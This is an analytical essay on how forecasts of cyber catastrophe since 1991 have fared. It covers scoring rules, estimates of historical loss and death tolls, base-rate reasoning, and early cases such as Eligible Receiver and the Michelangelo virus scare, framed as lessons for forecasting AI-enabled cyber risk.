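# How well cybersecurity catastrophe forecasts have held up, and what that teaches AI risk forecasting

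## How warnings of computer disaster are scored

Since the early 1990s, officials, security experts, technology firms and insurers have warned of a cyber catastrophe, meaning a computer attack or failure that does very large harm to many victims at once. Some warned of thousands of deaths, others of tens of billions of dollars in losses. Many of the dates they named have passed, and people are now making similar forecasts about attacks that use artificial intelligence (AI). How good the old forecasts were depends a lot on what each forecaster committed to.

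In *Information Warfare*, the American security consultant Winn Schwartau (1994) recalls telling a congressional committee on 27 June 1991 that government and business computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". On 13 November 2026, Attar and Habib (2026) wrote in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* that their hedge fund, Bridgewater Associates, was investing on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within twelve months.

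Schwartau's line is a warning, meaning a statement that something bad could happen, with no date or probability, so no quiet year could prove him wrong. Elsewhere in the book he calls a future "computer Chernobyl" only a question of who and when. That claim sounds bolder but is even harder to disprove, because he treats the event as certain without setting a deadline. Bridgewater's line is a dated forecast that gives an event a probability and a deadline, so anyone can check on 13 November 2027 whether it happened.

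A scenario is a detailed story of a possible disaster, which planners use without claiming that it is likely. Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, gave a famous example to business executives in New York in his speech *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012). He said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the worst case, they would do several of these things at once, alongside a physical attack, and the result could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor". It is true that an event "could" happen whether its chance is 1% or 60%. Panetta was also asking Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, and a vivid story helps with that whether or not it is probable. The most destructive attack on a private company that he cited was a virus called Shamoon, which had ruined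 more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company, serious damage but far less than the disasters he described.

### The technical terms

Most of these stories need a way for one attacker to hurt many victims at once. One way is a worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help. A virus has to attach itself to an existing program or file before it can spread, according to IEEE's *Worm*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body. A worm doesn't, so it can reach computers its author never had in mind. Ransomware is a malicious program that locks data, or an attack that steals it, to extort payment. People who run it for profit need victims who can still pay, which gives them some reason to limit the damage.

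Attackers often get in through flaws in software. The makers issue patches to fix those flaws, but patching, the work of installing them, often runs late. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists reasons for the delay. The maker may need days, weeks or months to produce a patch, or may have stopped supporting the product. The customer may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown, test the patch first or retrain staff.

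A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix for it exists. The glossary entry *zero day attack* from NIST, the US standards institute, instead refers to a "previously unknown" flaw. If a flaw is announced before its patch is ready, an attack in between fits the first definition but not NIST's. Attar and Habib use "n-day" for a flaw whose patch came out before any known attack on it. Such flaws remain dangerous because attackers can use a patch to open-source software to locate the flaw, then easily target users who haven't installed the patch.

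An attacker who wants to derail a train or poison a water supply has to reach operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as power stations, water works and factories. NIST's *operational technology* also lists fire control systems and the devices that lock and unlock doors as examples. Panetta said that intruders had already got into control systems at some American plants. Such access is evidence of what an attacker could do, but a forecast must also address whether anyone wants to do it.

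### Severity and verdicts

People who argue about whether "the big one" has happened are often arguing about size. Three levels of severity keep the sizes apart:

- Level A: mass death, with a toll in the thousands, or the breakdown of a nation's essential services.
- Level B: one event that costs tens of billions of dollars.
- Level C: one event that costs about a billion dollars or more, or that stops essential services for days.

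Panetta was clearly talking about level A, since he compared the possible destruction to that of 11 September 2001. Bridgewater's forecast is harder to place because Attar and Habib put no dollar figure on "destabilizing" where they give their odds. A $20 billion loss would be level B, but it is less than a tenth of one percent of annual US output, and few economists would call that destabilizing. If a mid-sized event happens before November 2027, people could dispute whether the forecast came true.

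Resolution is the decision, after the date, whether the forecast event happened. A flat prediction that something will or will not happen then gets one of four verdicts. It is a hit if events went as described by the date given and a miss if they did not, whether it predicted disaster or no disaster. It is "partly right" if some specific element of it came true, not merely if something bad happened somewhere. For example, someone might have predicted a week-long national blackout by a certain year, and an attack on the grid cut power for an afternoon. A prediction "cannot be scored" if it has no date, or if it describes the event so loosely that two honest readers could disagree about whether it happened.

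Schwartau's 1991 testimony and Panetta's speech both belong there. A warning can be good advice even if the event never happens. Schwartau conceded in a 2000 preface that the electronic Pearl Harbor had not occurred, but said the debate had "contributed to greater security than I thought possible". If so, his warning was partly a self-defeating forecast, one that prompts people to prevent what it predicts. But anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can make the same claim, so it deserves belief only with separate evidence that defenders changed what they did and that the change mattered.

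Even carefully worded forecasts sometimes cannot be scored. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes a public contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether there would be a publicly reported cyberattack on global navigation satellites between 1 April 2022 and 31 May 2023. That wording specifies the event, the standard of evidence and the dates. Yet the organisers could not resolve six of the 43 questions, in several cases because a security company had stopped publishing the statistic needed to answer them.

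### Scores for probabilities

A forecast of one in three allows for both outcomes, so it can't be scored as simply right or wrong. Forecasts like this are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Someone who gave an event a 61% chance scores 0.61² = 0.37 if it does not happen and (0.61 − 1)² = 0.15 if it does. Someone with no idea could say 50% and score 0.25 either way.

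Metaculus instead uses a log score, 1 + log₂(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Brooks and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no forecast of 50% scores 0, a correct forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and inaccurate forecasts score below 0. Higher scores are better, the reverse of the Brier score.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
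|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.00 | −5.64 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | −3.32 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.44 | 0.11 | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 61% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.36 |

The top two rows matter most for catastrophes, which are rare. If a disaster strikes, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance did a good deal better than one who gave it 1%, because the first thought it five times as likely. Their Brier scores are close (0.90 and 0.98), but their log scores are clearly different. A forecaster who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity.

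A forecaster can also get a good average score without any skill. Of the tournament's 31 yes-or-no questions that resolved, 30 resolved to "no". A contestant who knew nothing about computers and answered 5% to every question would have finished with a Brier score of about 0.03, which looks excellent. Brooks and colleagues point out more generally that accuracy means little without some idea of how hard the questions were, and that difficulty is often a matter of opinion. It is best to compare forecasters who answered the same questions, or to measure how much better someone did than a forecast of the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind have happened.

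Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast. Even if Bridgewater's one in three is exactly right, there is a two in three chance that the year passes without a destabilizing attack. Thirty unrelated forecasts of one in three would still be weak evidence. About ten should come true, but luck alone could easily produce anything from five to fifteen, so a count of ten would also fit a true rate of a quarter and just about fit a half. Forecasts of cyber catastrophe provide even less evidence because they are related, and a single level B event could decide a dozen of them at once.

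A single result does shift the odds between rival forecasters a little. Suppose Bridgewater gives the attack it forecast a 33% chance and a doubter gives it 5%. A year without the attack favours the doubter by a factor of about 1.4 (95% against 67%), while an attack favours Bridgewater by a factor of nearly 7 (33% against 5%).

### Ways to misread the record

The old forecasts that reach us are not a representative sample. In 2012 a writer at the trade publication FierceGovernmentIT searched the Nexis news database for "cyber Pearl Harbor" and its variants to find out whether the people who used the phrase were unheeded prophets or doomsayers. The resulting article, *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*, which the Infowarrior mailing list reposted, gives June 1996 as the earliest public use, but Schwartau's book had been in print for two years by then. Techdirt's blog post *The Politicians Who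 Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* used the collection to mock the "Chicken Littles".

The search shows that officials kept repeating the phrase, but it cannot give a failure rate because it finds only alarming statements. It misses undramatic forecasts that came true, confident reassurances that proved false, and disasters that nobody foresaw, which left no quotation to find. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) report a complaint about one such failure of foresight: since 2016, many people have argued that the fixation on attacks against infrastructure left the United States watching for the wrong threat when Russia interfered in that year's presidential election.

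Vague wording also makes these warnings hard to score, because it lets both sides claim to have been right. In an introduction dated January 1995, Schwartau boasted that events had borne out nearly every prediction he had made, and listed stolen passwords, an espionage case and a bank that charged more than 100,000 New Yorkers twice for cash withdrawals. Five years later he granted that the central disaster had not come. Both statements are defensible. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert at a Washington think tank, separated two meanings of the title phrase. He found it hard to imagine a cyberattack that killed a lot of people, but easy to imagine one that took the country by surprise. Someone who believes the warnings can therefore count any damaging surprise attack as proof, while a sceptic can reply that it did not cause mass deaths.

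Scholars disagree about how loose the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" is. Lawson and Middleton studied 25 years of its use and found a largely stable meaning, catastrophic physical harm, though the claims often lacked evidence and were unclear about who would attack. Straub (2021), in *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, collects rival definitions, among them a cyberattack that supports a conventional military strike and a general reminder against complacency. He tests seven incidents against the idea, five of them data breaches. Judging by speeches like Panetta's, Lawson and Middleton better describe what officials meant, so it is fair to hold official warnings to level A. The range of definitions Straub collects explains why people can still argue that a cyber Pearl Harbor has already happened.

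The same standard applies to sceptics. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998, George Smith objected that the menacing scenarios had remained "only scenarios". That was a fair description of the record at the time. But his answer to the title's question, "Not Likely", gave no number or date, so, like Schwartau's warning, it cannot be scored as a forecast. Straub notes that several things Smith thought unlikely or unimportant have since happened.

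The last mistake is to treat the share of experts who answer "yes" as the probability of the event. Suppose 61 of 100 experts answer "yes" when asked whether a major attack will come by some date, and that each says yes if they think it more likely than not. Those 61 might put the probability at anything from 51% to 100%, and the other 39 at anything from 0% to just under 50%, so the average could be as low as 31% or as high as 80%. The Brier scores worked out above are for a person who said "61%" and shouldn't be applied to a poll in which 61% said "yes".

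Unanimous forecasts can also be hard to score. For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, who all expected attacks to be constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive over the next 18 months. Their agreement doesn't show how confident they were, because fifty people who each thought this slightly more likely than not would also have been unanimous. The two journalists say they write "neither to forecast nor frighten", and they don't define "highly disruptive" by cost or length of outage. When the 18 months end in May 2028, readers will therefore be able to argue either that the forecast came true or that it didn't.

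## What large cyber events have cost since 1998

Scoring a forecast of a $50 billion cyberattack requires knowing what earlier attacks cost. Until a few years ago, nobody had collected those figures in one place. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral student at the University of Kent, has now published several versions of a list. The fullest, in Johansmeyer (2026), *Rewriting History*, covers 24 events from 1998 to 2024.

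The list includes events that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and hit a significant number of victims. He chose that threshold because a round $1 billion would have excluded two events from an already small set. He searched the public internet for cost estimates and found 93 of them in 20 sources, many of which were "worst viruses ever" articles on popular websites and company blogs. If an event had only one estimate, he used it. If several were close together, he used a figure near the average or the one from the most credible source. If they differed widely, he weighed the sources and picked one estimate.

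| Event | Year | What it was | Published estimates ($bn) | Johansmeyer's choice ($bn) | In 2025 dollars ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | Email worm | 30–37.1 | 37 | 73 |
| MyDoom | 2004 | Email worm | 4–38.5 | 38 | 72.8 |
| Klez | 2001 | Email worm | 9–19.8 | 18.9 | 39.6 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Email worm | 7.7–15 | 15 | 32.3 |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Destructive worm aimed at Ukraine | 3–57 | 10 | 13 |
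| WannaCry | 2017 | Ransomware worm | 4 | 4 | 5.2 |
| CrowdStrike | 2024 | Software failure, not an attack | 1–5.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Change Healthcare | 2024 | Attack on a US health payments firm | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The 24 events cost about $356 billion in total, in 2025 dollars. The 14 that happened between 1998 and 2004 account for 82% of that. The worst year was 2003, at about $132 billion. No event after 2008 cost as much as the list's average of $14.8 billion.

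Five events cost more than $20 billion in 2025 dollars, which puts them clearly at level B (one event that costs tens of billions). They are the four email worms in the table and Yaha, a 2003 worm that came out of the conflict between India and Pakistan. NotPetya is borderline because it cost $10 billion at the time, or $13 billion in 2025 dollars, and so counts only if "tens of billions" starts at $10 billion. Anyone who scores a forecast on NotPetya alone should state the threshold they used.

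Nearly all 24 events reach level C (about a billion dollars or more), but the list undercounts events of that size because Johansmeyer leaves out attacks on a single victim. It omits the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which Johansmeyer puts at $1.4 billion, and the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

This work has produced several different totals, mostly because Johansmeyer updated the list of events and adjusted for inflation. The first version had 21 events and a total of $310.4 billion in 2023 dollars. In the second, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he added four events worth $5.7 billion, adjusted the older ones for another year of inflation at 3%, and got $326.4 billion. For the 2026 paper he revised the list again and moved to 2025 dollars. The events in that paper add up to about $356 billion, but its summary by category adds up to $377.9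 billion. Three of the four category totals are about 6% too high, which is what two extra years of 3% inflation would add, so $356 billion is probably the figure to use.

### How solid the figures are

Just over $203 billion of the total, or 57%, comes from four worms whose figures depend at least partly on estimates by mi2g, a British security firm. In the early 2000s, mi2g published damage estimates for one worm after another without disclosing its method. Johansmeyer used mi2g's numbers to choose his figures for SoBig, Klez and Swen (another 2003 worm), and he kept $38 billion for MyDoom partly because mi2g had estimated $38.5 billion. Critics accused mi2g of spreading fear, and a firm that sells security has an obvious reason to publish high estimates.

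Agreement between sources does little to confirm these estimates. Five of the eight estimates for MyDoom are exactly $38 billion, and people seem to have copied the number from each other. For the oldest event, the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". Johansmeyer chose $1 billion and called this "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

He answers such doubts by saying that exaggerated estimates make cyber losses look too large, and that even the exaggerated totals are modest. That is a fair reply about the overall scale of losses, but it doesn't support the steep decline he also reports, because inflated figures for the early worms would produce a decline by themselves.

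NotPetya is much better documented, yet published estimates of its cost differ by a factor of 19. Russian military intelligence launched it at Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to at least 65 countries. Most people cite the White House's figure of $10 billion. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* lists the losses that six large companies disclosed, from $870 million at the drugmaker Merck down to $129 million at the manufacturer Reckitt Benckiser. These total about $2.3 billion, so the remaining $7.7 billion in the White House figure is an estimate of everyone else's losses.

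In *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (2021), Welburn and Strong of the think tank RAND instead modelled how a stoppage at one firm spreads through the economy to others. Johansmeyer reports their range for NotPetya as $3 billion to $57 billion and rejects both ends as outliers. The upper figure may well be too high, but knock-on losses are real, and adding up what the direct victims reported will miss them.

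WannaCry struck a month before NotPetya and is usually estimated to have cost $4 billion, a figure from the modelling firm Cyence. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* uses $8 billion, from a 2019 Harvard Business Review article.

For the most recent events, Johansmeyer tends to choose low figures. In 2023 criminals stole data from many organisations that used a file-transfer program called MOVEit. Other analysts multiplied the number of stolen records by $165 each and estimated a loss of between $9.9 billion and $15.8 billion. Johansmeyer pointed out that by this method the software firm Nuance would have lost $198 million, more than twice what NotPetya cost it. He settled on $1 billion for the whole event after informal talks with insurers. For the CrowdStrike outage, he preferred Cyence's $1.7 billion to a rival firm's $5.4 billion because insurers' own losses looked small.

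Each of these choices is defensible, but he took high estimates for the big early worms and low ones for recent events, which makes the decline look steeper. On his figures, losses averaged $42 billion a year in 1998–2004 and $3 billion a year in 2017–2024, a fourteenfold drop. As a rough check, using the lowest published estimates for the four biggest worms and the highest for MOVEit and CrowdStrike changes the averages to $25 billion and $5 billion. Using RAND's upper figure for NotPetya as well raises the later average to $13 billion, about half the earlier one. Losses probably did fall, but we can't tell from these data whether they fell by about half or by more than 90%.

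### Comparison with natural disasters

Even at face value, 27 years of large cyber events cost about as much as one year of natural disasters. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, gives disaster losses of $280 billion for 2023 and $318 billion for 2024. (The disaster figures have problems of their own. In slides from January 2026, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, he puts 2024 at $635.8 billion, double his other figure.)

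The comparison is somewhat unfair because the disaster totals include many modest storms and floods, while his cyber list includes no event below $800 million and no attack on a single victim. Comparing the largest single events avoids this problem. SoBig cost $37 billion in 2003, if mi2g's estimate is right. Eling puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 at about $125 billion and that of the 2011 Japanese tsunami at $210 billion.

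Johansmeyer attributes the gap to cyber damage being easier to reverse than physical damage. After Hurricane Ida in 2021, crews faced tens of thousands of separate repairs and often had to clear debris to reach them. A company with good backups can restore a wiped computer without waiting for debris to be cleared. This argument is weaker for attacks that wreck machinery, which many of the warnings described.

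The size of losses relative to the economy also matters. An analysis from the Irregular Warfare Initiative estimates that cyberattacks cost Russia $1.85 billion in 2017, or 0.12% of its annual output. Both WannaCry and Russia's own NotPetya hit Russian firms that year. Insurance scholars have proposed a threshold of 0.2% to 2% for a single severe event, so Russia's losses for the whole year were below the low end of that range.

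### Deaths

It is hard to show that a cyberattack killed someone. Such deaths are most likely in hospitals, but patients die there every day, and a death during an attack may be unrelated to it. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing large groups of patients.

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describe the method in detail in an earlier draft. They identified 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and matched them to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. At each attacked hospital, they compared patients who were there when the attack began with patients whose stay had ended in the five weeks before. The first group would be sicker even without an attack, because sicker patients tend to stay longer and a long stay is more likely to overlap with any given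 date. So they made the same comparison at other hospitals in the same state, leaving out those close enough to receive diverted patients, and subtracted that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals. The result should be the effect of the attack, as long as hospitals couldn't anticipate it and change which patients they admitted.

In the published version, Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised in-hospital deaths among these patients by 1.27 percentage points, or by 1.40 points when they compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked later. The average death rate in the samples was about 3.7%, so the relative increase was 34% to 38%. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points for the first. They found no significant increase at neighbouring hospitals, although the draft shows that those hospitals absorbed most of the displaced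 patients.

However, deaths counted up to 30 days after the hospital stay did not show a similar rise in the draft. Some of the patients who died may have died within weeks anyway, or the effect may have been too small to detect over the longer period. The draft's main estimate of in-hospital deaths was also lower, at 0.77 points, so the size of the effect depends on details of the analysis.

Two years before the final paper came out, SecureWorld (2024) reported 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years. The ratio between those numbers is about the same as the ratio between the draft's two estimates (0.77 and 1.2 points). If deaths scale in proportion to the estimates, the published estimates imply about 70 to 80 deaths. Patients outside Medicare would add to that, but even several times as many deaths would total a few hundred over 74 attacks, whereas a level A event means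 thousands at once.

Few individual deaths have a confirmed link to an attack. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites one confirmed death and 170 incidents of patient harm after the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. Two older cases are less certain. In 2019 ransomware locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days. According to *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*, a lawsuit alleged that staff therefore missed a warning from a fetal heartbeat monitor, and that the baby suffered brain damage and died nine months later. The case was settled, which leaves the cause of death unproven. In the other case, news outlets blamed a woman's death in Germany on delays in emergency care during a cyberattack.

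Official counts probably miss some deaths. Straw and colleagues note that hospitals sometimes silence staff, and that an attack can disable the system staff use to report harm. They found 132 distinct harms in 59 studies and another 184 in Reddit posts. The mix of medical specialties differed between the two sources. Both figures include delays and risks as well as deaths, so they don't measure the death toll.

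There is also weak statistical evidence linking WannaCry to patient deaths. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals, found a higher mortality index in 2017 at hospitals that WannaCry had affected. But the index covers far more time than the attack lasted, and hospitals with neglected computers may have had other problems that raised it that year.

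Attacks still interrupt urgent care. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident forced the University of New Mexico's health system to divert ambulances, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

### What 35 years without a level A event prove

No known cyber event from 1991 to 2025 killed thousands of people or broke down a nation's essential services. A 35-year record without a known catastrophe of that kind falls well short of showing that the danger was imaginary.

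Suppose a level A event has the same probability, p, every year, and that one year has no effect on the next. Then the chance of 35 years in a row without one is (1 − p)³⁵. If p were 20%, that chance would be about 1 in 2,500, so anyone who expected a catastrophe every five years was almost certainly wrong. If p were 5%, it would be 17%, so 35 years without one would not be very surprising.

The 95% upper bound on the annual chance of a catastrophe, p, is the value that would make 35 years without one only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)³⁵ = 0.05 gives p = 8.2%, which compounds to about 58% over ten years. By this common standard, 35 years without a catastrophe can't rule out a better-than-even chance of one in the next decade. Because the bound is only a ceiling, the record is also consistent with a chance as low as one in a million.

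People often use Laplace's rule to get a single best guess. If there were s events in n years, the rule puts the chance of one next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events in 35 years, that is 1 in 37, or 2.7%, and the same reasoning gives about a 22% chance of at least one in the next ten years. The rule assumes that, before any data, every annual probability from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. This assumption favors the pessimists, because hardly anyone in 1991 thought a 90% annual chance of mass death was as plausible as a 1% chance.

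Both numbers also rely on a constant rate, which is the bigger problem. Far fewer hospitals, banks and power companies depended on networked computers in 1991, so a quiet year then is poor evidence about a year now. If only the last 15 years are comparable, the upper bound rises to 18% a year and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 17. But defenders may have improved faster than attackers, in which case today's rate could be lower than the whole record suggests. A sudden jump in what attackers can do would make all the quiet years less informative.

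### Heavy tails and the limits of extrapolation

Many cyber losses have been recorded in dollars, so we can ask how often one should be larger than any seen so far. These losses seem to have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. SoBig and MyDoom alone account for 41% of the dollar losses in Johansmeyer's list.

The standard formula for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss exceeding x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest loss counted ($0.8 billion in this case), and the exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. A loss 100 times as large is 10,000 times as rare if α is 2, but only 10 times as rare if α is 0.5. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the mean of a real sample tends to keep rising as more events are added. Actual losses can't exceed the world's wealth, so the formula must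 fail above some loss size, but past data can't show what that size is.

Two points on the curve give a crude estimate of α. All 24 events cost at least $0.8 billion, and ten cost at least $13 billion, which implies an α of about 0.31. We can test this fit at $243 billion, the low figure in a 2015 scenario of an American blackout commissioned by the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The fit implies about four events above that size since 1998 (24 × (0.8/243)^0.31), but there were none. If the expected number were four, the chance of seeing none would be about 2%, so the fit is probably bad.

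A better method uses all 24 losses and finds the exponent that makes them most probable. This gives an exponent of about 0.50 and an expected 1.4 events above $243 billion. The chance of seeing none would then be roughly one in four, so their absence is unremarkable. But the early worms, whose cost estimates are doubtful, still dominate the fit. Fitting the same formula to only the seven events after 2008 gives a very different result.

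| Data used | Exponent | A loss above $243 billion should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Two points, 1998–2024 | 0.31 | once in 7 years |
| All 24 losses, 1998–2024 | 0.50 | once in 19 years |
| Seven losses, 2009–2024 | 1.0 | once in about 850 years |

The last row rests on only seven events, so it is less reassuring than it looks. An exponent of 0.65 or 1.4 would fit them nearly as well, implying once in about 90 years or once in nearly 7,000. Two people using the same list and formula can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 40 if one trusts the early figures and the other thinks the world changed after 2008.

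Because there are few past losses to study, and victims sometimes hide them, Eling and two colleagues instead modelled six specific disaster scenarios. They traced how a stoppage in one industry would reduce output in others until all had recovered. The largest estimated loss was $62 billion, from an attack on American hospitals. With more optimistic assumptions about disruption and recovery, the estimate for the same attack was $6 billion.

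## 1991 to 2000: the first warnings, the Michelangelo virus and the year 2000 bug

The earliest loss on Johansmeyer's list dates from 1998, seven years after the first warnings. The people who first spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" had almost no large attacks to reason from.

A short biography, the Journal of Information Warfare's *Winn Schwartau*, credits Schwartau with coining the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in his 1991 testimony. By 1995 defence contractors were using it too. Ronald Gove of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which sold computer security, said at a conference on information warfare, "I believe we are facing an electronic Pearl Harbor." The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, which took the quotation from the trade paper Computerworld, also records his reason, which was that anyone with a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience could do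 a lot of damage. In January 1997 a report by a Pentagon advisory board recommended spending $580 million on security research. One of the report's main authors was an SAIC executive, as George Smith pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology. SAIC's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make Gove wrong.

John Deutch, then director of the CIA, was more careful. At a Senate hearing on 25 June 1996, Senator Sam Nunn asked him whether the country would need an electronic Pearl Harbor before it took the danger seriously. Deutch said he didn't know whether one would come, but was prepared to predict "some very, very large and uncomfortable incidents" (Weiner, 1996). In his prepared testimony, Deutch (1996) said that hacking tools were easy to get, but that an attacker also needed detailed knowledge of the target, access to it and a way to judge whether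 the attack would work. He added that a threat requires intent as well as capability, and that American agencies had only begun to look for evidence of intent. His analysis has aged better than a scenario in the magazine Government Executive (1997), in which cutting off Detroit's power might take little more than guessing a password.

Gove's warning, like Schwartau's, had no date and can't be scored. Deutch's "incidents" had no date or size either, though most readers would count the email worms of 2000 to 2004. He came closest to a dated forecast when he said that the organised threat from states and other groups would grow "over the next decade". That sets a deadline of 2006 but no measure of growth, and nobody had a baseline. Three weeks before he spoke, the minority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote in *Security in Cyberspace* (1996) that "little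 data has been assembled" for a reliable assessment of the threat. *Defensive Information Warfare* similarly admits that nobody had found a "smoking keyboard".

The best-known number from these years was an estimate of 250,000 intrusions into Pentagon computers in 1995. Smith traced it to about 500 reported incidents. The agency behind the estimate believed that victims reported only 0.2% of intrusions, so it multiplied by 500. If it had assumed that they reported 5%, the estimate would have been 10,000.

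### Eligible Receiver

In June 1997 the Pentagon ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. They attacked the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight American cities, then the military's own networks. The script also included physical attacks, including a ship hijacking and a hostage-taking at a satellite tracking station. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the exercise from declassified documents.

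According to Security Magazine, the attacks on the grid and emergency lines were a tabletop game, which the players described but did not carry out. But the team did break into military computers, using ordinary equipment and tools from the internet. SC Magazine, citing a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that the team entered the National Military Command Center on the first day, and that many systems had very simple passwords or none. The red team's chief targeting officer later said they had used only about 30% of what they had prepared.

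Officials then presented the exercise as proof that the team could take down the power grid as well. In July 1998 John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said the Pentagon hadn't let the team take down the country's power, but had "made them prove that they knew how to do it". Smith objected that the Pentagon never published the proof. He also thought it was silly to assume, as the team did, that an email about a 911 outage would make everyone who read it call 911 and crash the system. Many people who relied on 911 had no internet access at the time.

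A month before Hamre's speech, the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, warned senators of "a window of opportunity for an electronic Pearl Harbor". But he and the CIA's director, George Tenet, conceded that random hackers were the more immediate problem, according to Government Executive's *Experts warn of danger of cyber attacks* (1998).

In February 1998 intruders got into Pentagon systems, and a briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed the episode as confirming Eligible Receiver's findings. It did confirm that the defences were weak, but the intruders were two Californian teenagers who did little harm. An exercise can't show how often a real enemy will attack, because its planners decide in advance that an attack will happen. Eligible Receiver tested only one part of its scenario. It still led the Pentagon to set up its first joint command for defending its networks in December 1998,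 which later grew into US Cyber Command.

### The Michelangelo virus

The antivirus business made the first mass forecast with a date. The Michelangelo virus spread on floppy disks and hid in the part of a disk that a computer reads at startup. If someone started an infected PC on 6 March of any year, the virus overwrote parts of the hard disk and made everything on it inaccessible. The forecasts for 1992 could therefore be tested on a date known in advance, Friday 6 March.

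*Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) gives a day-by-day timeline of the scare, which took off in late January after news that a PC maker had shipped up to 500 infected machines. One early wire story put the number of computers at risk in the hundreds of thousands. By 11 February it was five million, a figure from John McAfee, whose company was the largest seller of antivirus software. In *The Little Virus That Didn't* (Smith), McAfee says he got it from a study that found the virus on 15% of computers at 600 sites. In January, though, he had said that Michelangelo made up 14% of infection reports, so someone may have confused the share of reports with the share of computers. McAfee also says he offered reporters a range of "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick".

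| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| John McAfee, February | As many as 5 million PCs infected worldwide | Cannot be scored, because it gives only a ceiling |
| John McAfee, 2 March | Over a million PCs infected already | Miss |
| Klaus Brunnstein, Hamburg University, 3 March | About half a million German PCs will lose their data on Friday | Miss |
| Charles Rutstein, security researcher | At most 10,000 PCs infected worldwide | Probably a hit |

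Reporters who went looking for victims found a few thousand damaged computers worldwide, including 2,400 at a New Jersey college that turned out to have been reported by mistake. The phone company AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. McAfee later estimated a total of 10,000 by counting the victims who had called him and guessing that they were 5% of all victims. The highest of these figures, about 20,000, comes from a student project at Stanford University and is only 0.4% of five million.

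An infected computer could escape damage if its owner removed the virus or left the computer off that day. McAfee said that precautions partly explained the low damage. A USA Today reporter went further and claimed that "everyone's PC would have crashed" without the publicity. People did take precautions. In some places they queued around the block for antivirus software, and the software firm Symantec said more than 250,000 users had obtained its free removal tool.

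IBM could test the claim because it had logged virus incidents for years among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly at large organisations, as White, Kephart and Chess (1995) describe in *Computer Viruses*. Michelangelo was not very common on those PCs. White and his colleagues estimated that it would destroy about as many hard disks on 6 March as ordinary hardware failures would that day.

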